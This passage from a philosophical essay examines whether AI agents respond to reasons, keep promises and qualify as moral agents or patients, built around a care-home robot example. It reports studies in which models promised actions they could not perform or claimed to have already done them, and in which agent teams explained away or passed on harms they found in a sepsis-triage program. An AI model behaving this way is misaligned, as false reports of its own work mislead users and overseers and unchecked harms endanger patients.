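Storing more text does not solve the problem. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models could retrieve a fact almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text when asked for it, but they did much worse when they had to notice for themselves that it was time to act. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists related failures on long tasks, in which agents repeat failed actions, lose track of requirements or drift away from what they discovered earlier. Similarly, the robot might be able to quote its promise to return for the table but still fail to do so.

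A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it cannot keep a promise to remind the user tomorrow, however much it remembers. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind, with different sets of tools. Without suitable tools, and without being told what they could do after the conversation, four open models of 8 to 14 billion weights promised things they could not do, or claimed to have already done them, in 45.9 percent of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4 percent.

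Telling the open models about their limits cut their failures nearly in half when they had no suitable tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised to do something later without calling the tool needed to do it. Tang and colleagues thus distinguish an agent that lacks the means to keep its promise from one that has the means but doesn't use them, though the user gets no reminder in either case.

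### Teams in which nobody checks

Working with others can also make an agent less careful. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let people overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear it too. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

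In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found something similar among language model agents. They asked either a single agent or a team to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

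The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first requirement. That would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, it could treat no more than 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases.

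Teams gave more weight to money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another team.

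Srinivasan and colleagues then looked at what the agents did. In the sepsis task, teams tested the whole program less often and discovered fewer harmful results. When they did find harm, they were less likely to try to fix it, and more often passed the problem on or explained it away. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to 3.9 points:

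share explained = (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

This is strong evidence of a link, but the 84 percent figure may be too high. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. Putting one agent in charge of safety and letting it change any part of the program worked better. The most reliable remedy also included a written description of what safety required.

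Each programmer could do its own part well without intending that the team build a safe program. In Bratman's terms, their plans meshed, but they may not have shared the intention. Telling all the agents that they are responsible does not settle who will check, so each can still leave it to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues add that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that interfered with everyone else's work could also cause harm. When the robot's battery runs low, it may likewise have been told only to hold up its end of the table, so someone's job has to include making sure the table arrives safely.

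### Architecture, memory and standing

A robot that lets go of a table without warning may lack any of several things, some of them architectural. If nothing in the robot represents the next three minutes, it cannot work out that its battery will fail before the table gets to the day room. Training might give it a habit of warning people at low charge, but the habit could fail in an unusually long corridor. A robot that reconsiders its plan every second needs a different way of choosing, and a chatbot that cannot run tomorrow needs a scheduler. Engineers can supply all of these. How a team divides its work is also architectural, so naming a safety lead could help without any change to the models.

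Other failures come from missing memory. The robot may plan well and agree to come back, but lose the agreement when it restarts at the charger. Saving the agreement to a file is an easy improvement, but the results on prospective memory suggest that it is not enough, because the robot must also recognise, in the middle of another task, that it is time to return.

Standing, by contrast, depends on how other people treat the robot. If the manager can call the robot away at any moment, the nurse has no secure claim to its help, however well it plans and remembers. The care home could change this with a rule that nobody may call the robot away while it is helping a member of staff carry something, unless that person releases the robot. The robot's side of the arrangement would then be binding in practice, at least on the care home. For the nurse to be bound in return, the staff would have to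 accept that she owed the robot an explanation if she walked off and left it holding the table.

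## Whether anything must matter to the machine

If the nurse walked off and left a colleague holding the table, the colleague would mind. The robot might hold on, send her a message and eventually lower its end, all without minding. Some philosophers think nothing can be a reason for such a machine, because a consideration is a reason for someone only if something matters to them.

In one sense, the time of a dose matters to a robot if delivering it on time is one of the robot's goals. Most planning robots easily meet the requirement that things matter to them in this sense. Critics of machine agency mean something more demanding, such as caring whether one gets things right, having one's own existence at stake, or being able to feel pleasure and pain. Each of these requirements needs its own argument, because a creature can meet one without meeting another. A bacterium's existence depends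 on what it does, but it presumably feels nothing, and a mouse can feel pain without caring whether its beliefs are accurate.

### Caring about getting things right

The American philosopher John Haugeland objected that "Computers don't give a damn", a line that Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes in an article about trusting algorithms with life-and-death decisions. He explained the idea in a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. The night nurse's note is about the patient only because people give ink marks their meaning. Haugeland called meaning of this kind derivative, and asked what it takes for anything to have original meaning, which it does not borrow from something else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

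1. A thought is about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on how that thing is.
2. Thinkers expose themselves to being wrong by taking risks. Scientists, for example, adopt laws that rule out certain results, and then run experiments that might produce those results anyway.
3. A conflict between law and result leads nowhere unless somebody cares about it and tries to resolve it.
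4. When every attempt fails, somebody has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.
5. Computers cannot take this kind of responsibility.

Haugeland did not base this on the weaknesses of the computers of his day. Programs at the time could not reliably translate "The box was in the pen", because they could not work out that the size of boxes was relevant and that "pen" must therefore mean a playpen. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, but that does not show that they care whether the translation is right. Haugeland also rejected John Searle's argument that a computer cannot understand Chinese because a person could follow its program without understanding Chinese. He said nobody had suggested that the part of the system that follows the rules would understand the language.

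He denied responsibility to computers because they cannot refuse to run their highest-priority program, whereas people can refuse to follow a rule. This argument treats the program and the instructions as one thing, but they are separate in a language model. The program is the arithmetic that turns text into probabilities, and the model can no more refuse it than the nurse can refuse the chemistry of her neurons. The instructions are part of the text, and models often refuse to follow them.

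The strongest reply to Haugeland is to accept most of his argument and ask what giving a damn consists in. In the interview he describes it as a committed effort to resolve conflicts, not a feeling, and a machine might make such an effort. Suppose the care robot's log records a dose as given, but the tablet is still on the tray. A robot that cared would count the tablets, ask the nurse and keep the entry open until it knew what had happened, even if this made its record look worse. By this standard, some models in earlier experiments cared very little, such as the one that wrote down a safety concern and then ignored it. But their failure was in what they did, and better models might not share it.

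The willingness to give up a whole theory is harder to find in a machine. A robot with fixed weights can revise its judgment about one patient, but it may not be able to conclude that its whole idea of good care is wrong. Few nurses reach that conclusion either, and Haugeland required this willingness only of some people, some of the time. If a practice can depend on a few members who are willing to overturn it, an individual robot may not need to be one of them.

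*Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which applies Haugeland's early work to language models, suggests an objection to this reply. It treats care and responsibility as preconditions of understanding, and criticises "additive" theories of understanding. On the paper's view, engineers could not take a system that already understands charts and then add concern for accuracy, because without that concern the system would not understand charts. This may be right, but it leaves open whether a robot that pursues every discrepancy lacks the concern.

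### Having something to lose

Bickhard argued that present robots are not truly social because they do not have to keep themselves in existence. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same idea to all agency. Their model case is a bacterium, which continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and swims towards sugar and away from poison.

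Barandiaran and Almendros turn these features into three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself, its norms must arise from what it needs to keep going, and it must be the source of what it does. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but is not its source, and so has not acted. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT clearly fails the first two conditions, since it does not maintain itself and its developers set the standard for what counts as an error. It partly fails the third because it acts only in response to prompts, although memory and tools bring it closer to meeting that condition.

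They also say that such a model never recognises its mistakes unless someone prompts it. That claim is out of date, because models that reason in writing now often correct their own steps unprompted. This does not affect their main argument, since a model that catches its own errors still has nothing to lose by making them.

A more serious difficulty is that what is good for a system is not the same as what is correct. The need to survive explains why poison is bad for a bacterium, but not why it is wrong for a nurse to falsify a chart, especially if the false entry would save her job. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people sustain more than their bodies. On their view, each of us is also a network of habits that keeps itself going through what we do, and our norms express the resulting identity. One of the two authors, for instance, identifies as a philosopher and so struggles to write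 the paper well. This explains a good deal about motivation, but a nurse whose identity centred on never getting caught would still be wrong to falsify the chart.

If habits count, it is also easier to imagine a machine that qualifies. Engineers could give the care robot a memory that deletes any routine it stops practising. The robot would then have a way of working to lose, though not a life. But it is hard to see how the threat of deletion could make the patient's bad night a reason for the robot if it was not one already. The robot would respond to the same facts in the same way, and the new danger would have nothing to do with the patient.

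Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents on a rival view that defines mental states by how they process information. They reject that view as too liberal, because an output is not yet an action. Their argument is therefore persuasive only if agency begins with living things, and someone who holds the reasons view can accept that bacteria are one kind of agent without making them the standard for every other kind.

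### Having felt pain

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. A woman asks one of them to step off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. In her view, a moral reason has to matter to the agent, and nothing can matter to a being without feelings. At most, an algorithm's values would be a list of numerically weighted items. She concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that beings that do not value cannot act for moral reasons.

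Véliz draws a similar conclusion about autonomy. She argues that to form an idea of a good life and pursue it, an agent needs some feel for what is pleasant, meaningful or satisfying. She thinks a basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain is enough, and that we need not have felt every pain ourselves. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

In 2021 she also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Language models have weakened that point, since they often change course when a user gives an argument, though some also do so when the user merely insists. Her point about proxies holds up better. A robot with the rule of never making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would still track tears rather than suffering. People also rely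 on tears as a sign of suffering, though. The important test is whether they notice when the sign misleads them, and researchers can give a robot that test without knowing whether it feels anything.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the fullest reply. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and argues that none of them requires it:

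- Noticing what is morally relevant: we can learn that someone is in pain by being told, without feeling anything ourselves.
- Treating it as a reason: if the quick way home would injure a bystander, Aleks counts the injury against taking it.
- Adjusting the decision: someone dividing money between two people would divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other.

Feelings help people to do these things quickly, but they also mislead them. If we learned that no feeling had influenced a woman's careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

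Véliz can answer that such a person has felt some pain and so still understands what it is. Semler doubts that this experience explains the person's moral understanding. Having been sad does not enable someone to understand depression, and we know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine what its pain is like. Defenders of Véliz therefore have to explain why feeling a little pain would enable someone to understand all of morality, including wrongs quite unlike that pain. Semler admits that the opposing claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness.

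Psychopaths are the closest we have to a test case. Véliz notes that they can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently, yet lack guilt and sympathy, and she concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Semler replies that they may understand morality perfectly well and still be bad moral agents. Psychopaths also tend to have trouble controlling their behaviour, which could explain their failures even if missing feelings play no part. We cannot tell from the evidence which explanation is right, so we can learn little from it about a robot that feels nothing but controls itself well.

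Feeling might still give a sense of how much pain matters, and a robot without feeling would have to take people's word for that. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many such systems would not be responsible for what they did because they would defer to people's moral judgement. A nurse who has never had kidney stones also takes her patient's word for how bad they are, but she decides for herself what to do about the pain. A robot that deferred only about the severity of pain would likewise decide for itself what to do, unlike one that looked up what people would do in each case.

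### What we cannot know about other minds

Gudmunsen also argues more directly that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency for non-humans. The argument is that we do not know which non-humans are conscious, so our judgements about which of them are moral agents cannot depend on whether they are conscious.

The obvious objection is that a condition can be real even if nobody can check it. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of what people call "water" is H₂O and half is a different chemical, and nobody there could ever tell the two apart. It would be strange to say that half of their statements about water are false. Their word covers both liquids, and Gudmunsen thinks "moral agent" likewise covers beings whose consciousness we cannot detect.

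The comparison fails because the people on that planet can never identify H₂O, whereas Gudmunsen accepts that we know other humans are conscious. Our idea of a moral agent could come from the human case and include consciousness, even if we cannot tell whether a robot is conscious. Gudmunsen calls such a concept unjustifiably centred on humans. But a rule that blood donors must be free of a virus is the same rule for everyone, even if a reliable test exists only for some of them. The argument does show that anyone who makes consciousness a condition of moral agency may have to leave undecided whether many machines are moral agents.

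### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, gave two arguments against machine moral judgement. One is that no list of rules captures good moral judgement, so a machine would need something more, such as the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration or to have moral experiences. They held that robots cannot have any such ability. Semler replies that if the difficulty is in writing morality down as rules, the problem is a way of programming, not a lack of consciousness. Training a language model does not involve writing down a complete set of moral rules, so this argument is now much weaker.

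Purves and his colleagues' other argument applies even to a machine whose decisions are as good as a person's. To act for the right reasons, an agent needs suitable beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to take a fact as a reason. They thought that machines have neither, so even a machine that decided flawlessly would not act for the right reasons. On their view it would act for no reason at all, unlike Kant's shopkeeper, who charged fair prices for the wrong reason.

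Semler replies that beliefs and desires often involve no feeling. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, but it leads her to pack her passport for Zurich. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. An agent that believed helping strangers was right, and wanted to do what was right, would therefore be acting for a moral reason when it helped a stranger, even if it felt nothing.

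This shows at most that machines do not need feelings. They must still have the beliefs and desires, and Semler argues in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that existing AI systems have neither. Semler's claim is about present systems, and further research could overturn it, unlike the claim that no unfeeling machine could ever act for the right reasons.

### Companies and other groups

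Companies already seem to respond to reasons, although a company itself feels nothing. Christian List and Philip Pettit explained in *Group Agency* (2011) why such a group can have a view of its own. Suppose three managers of the care home vote on whether to delay the morning medication round. They agree that they should delay it if patients are sleeping badly and the drugs can safely wait, but not otherwise.

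| | Patients are sleeping badly | The drugs can wait | Delay the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the home adopted every majority view, it would accept both reasons for a delay but refuse to delay, and it could not give a family a coherent explanation. The managers can avoid this by voting only on the reasons and basing the decision on the results. The home will then delay the round, even though two of its three managers oppose a delay. It can defend the decision, and reverse it if a pharmacist reports that one of the drugs cannot wait.

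Gudmunsen uses the comparison with groups to argue that machines can have beliefs and goals. Many theorists hold that a group, such as a company, has a belief when its internal states play the right role and others can reasonably interpret them as that belief. Gudmunsen argues that a robot that meets the same conditions should also count as having the belief.

Defenders of the consciousness requirement can point out, as Semler notes, that companies have conscious members. The home considers its patients' sleep because its managers can care about it. Groups therefore show that an agent can respond to reasons without having feelings itself, but perhaps only if some of its members have them.

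This reply is fair, but it also helps the case for machines. If a group's concern can come from its members, a language model's concern might come from the people whose writing it learned from. The managers can still object when the home gets something wrong, and the nurses who work with the robot can do the same, but the writers have no such control over the model.

### All reasons or only moral ones

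The three requirements differ in how many reasons they cover. Haugeland's covers all of them, because a robot whose states were not about anything could not take the chart as evidence, let alone a patient's pain as a reason to help. Barandiaran and Almendros's requirement is also general, because they think every norm an agent has depends on the agent maintaining itself.

Véliz's argument applies to a narrower range of reasons, and is strongest for those that concern suffering, such as the patient's pain. Having felt pain would not help the robot see that a wet floor is a reason to take another corridor, or that an arithmetic error pointed out by a pharmacist is a reason to recalculate a dose. Even some moral reasons have little to do with feeling. A false chart entry is dishonest whether or not anyone suffers from it, and Semler observes that concepts such as equality do not obviously require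 experience.

Another, more general argument that something must matter comes from Bernard Williams, who claimed in 1979 that people have a reason to do something only if it connects, through sound deliberation, with something that already moves them. On his view, a robot with no goals would have no reasons to act. But the motives he had in mind include loyalties and projects as well as desires, and a person can have these without feeling anything at the time. A nurse who is too depressed to feel anything about her work still acts for a reason if she brings a drug at seven because it is due then.

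Raz would reject even Williams's requirement, since on his view the patient's exhaustion is a reason to let her sleep even if it does not motivate the robot. But her exhaustion can be the robot's motivating reason only if something in the robot disposes it to act on that reason. A goal or a standing concern could do this, and none of the arguments shows that the goal or concern has to be felt.

### What would follow for moral status

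It is unclear whether we would owe anything to machines that can respond to reasons without feeling anything. A moral patient is a being to whom we have moral duties. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be moral patients. They reached this conclusion by two separate routes, one based on consciousness and the other on robust agency. Robust agency means pursuing goals on the basis of something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps reflecting on them. They claimed only that we cannot confidently rule out the possibility that robust agency is enough for moral status.

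If agency were enough for moral status, much of the evidence about whether machines respond to reasons would also be evidence about their moral status. A robot that weighed reasons well, kept its commitments and revised its standards after reflection would have a stronger claim to moral consideration, whether or not it felt anything.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explore whether something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Philosophers have long recognised moral patients that are not moral agents. A bear that steals food from campers does no wrong, but it would be wrong to torture the bear for fun. Most have also assumed that every moral agent is a moral patient, and Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders called an exception "utterly unrealistic".

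Formosa and colleagues think a machine might be such an exception. They contrast a toaster whose designers gave it a warning light with an imaginary toaster that turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. A machine that could do this across many unfamiliar situations might be a limited kind of moral agent. But they suggest that moral patients must be able to experience their interests being served or frustrated, which a machine without consciousness could not do. This experience need not involve pleasure or pain. They describe a "philosophical Vulcan" that feels neither, but could still be a moral patient because it is conscious of its interests being frustrated.

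They raise this only as a possibility, and they deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. But the example of companies gives their suggestion some support. Closing a care home can wrong its patients and staff, but few people think it also wrongs the company, however well the company responded to reasons. Defenders of the agency route could reply that a company's goals exist only to serve people, whereas a machine might come to have goals that do not. They would still have to explain why frustrating those goals is bad for the machine if it experiences nothing.

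AI companies disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain and worth taking seriously. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, denies that AI systems are conscious or suffer, and thinks developers should avoid making them seem conscious. Véliz worries that treating algorithms as moral agents could let the people who built them escape blame. Formosa and colleagues accept that caution might justify treating some machines as if they were moral patients, but add that this would not make them moral patients.

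Semler's thesis argues that a machine without consciousness could still be a moral agent, but could not fill certain roles in the moral community. A dying patient, for example, might want company from someone who can share her fear. A robot that felt nothing could not give her that, even if it made every decision well. If Formosa and colleagues are right, the nurse's relations with the robot would also be one-sided. She could reasonably demand an explanation when it let go of the table early. But if she left it holding the table, she would owe the robot nothing, though she might owe the residents an apology for their late lunch.
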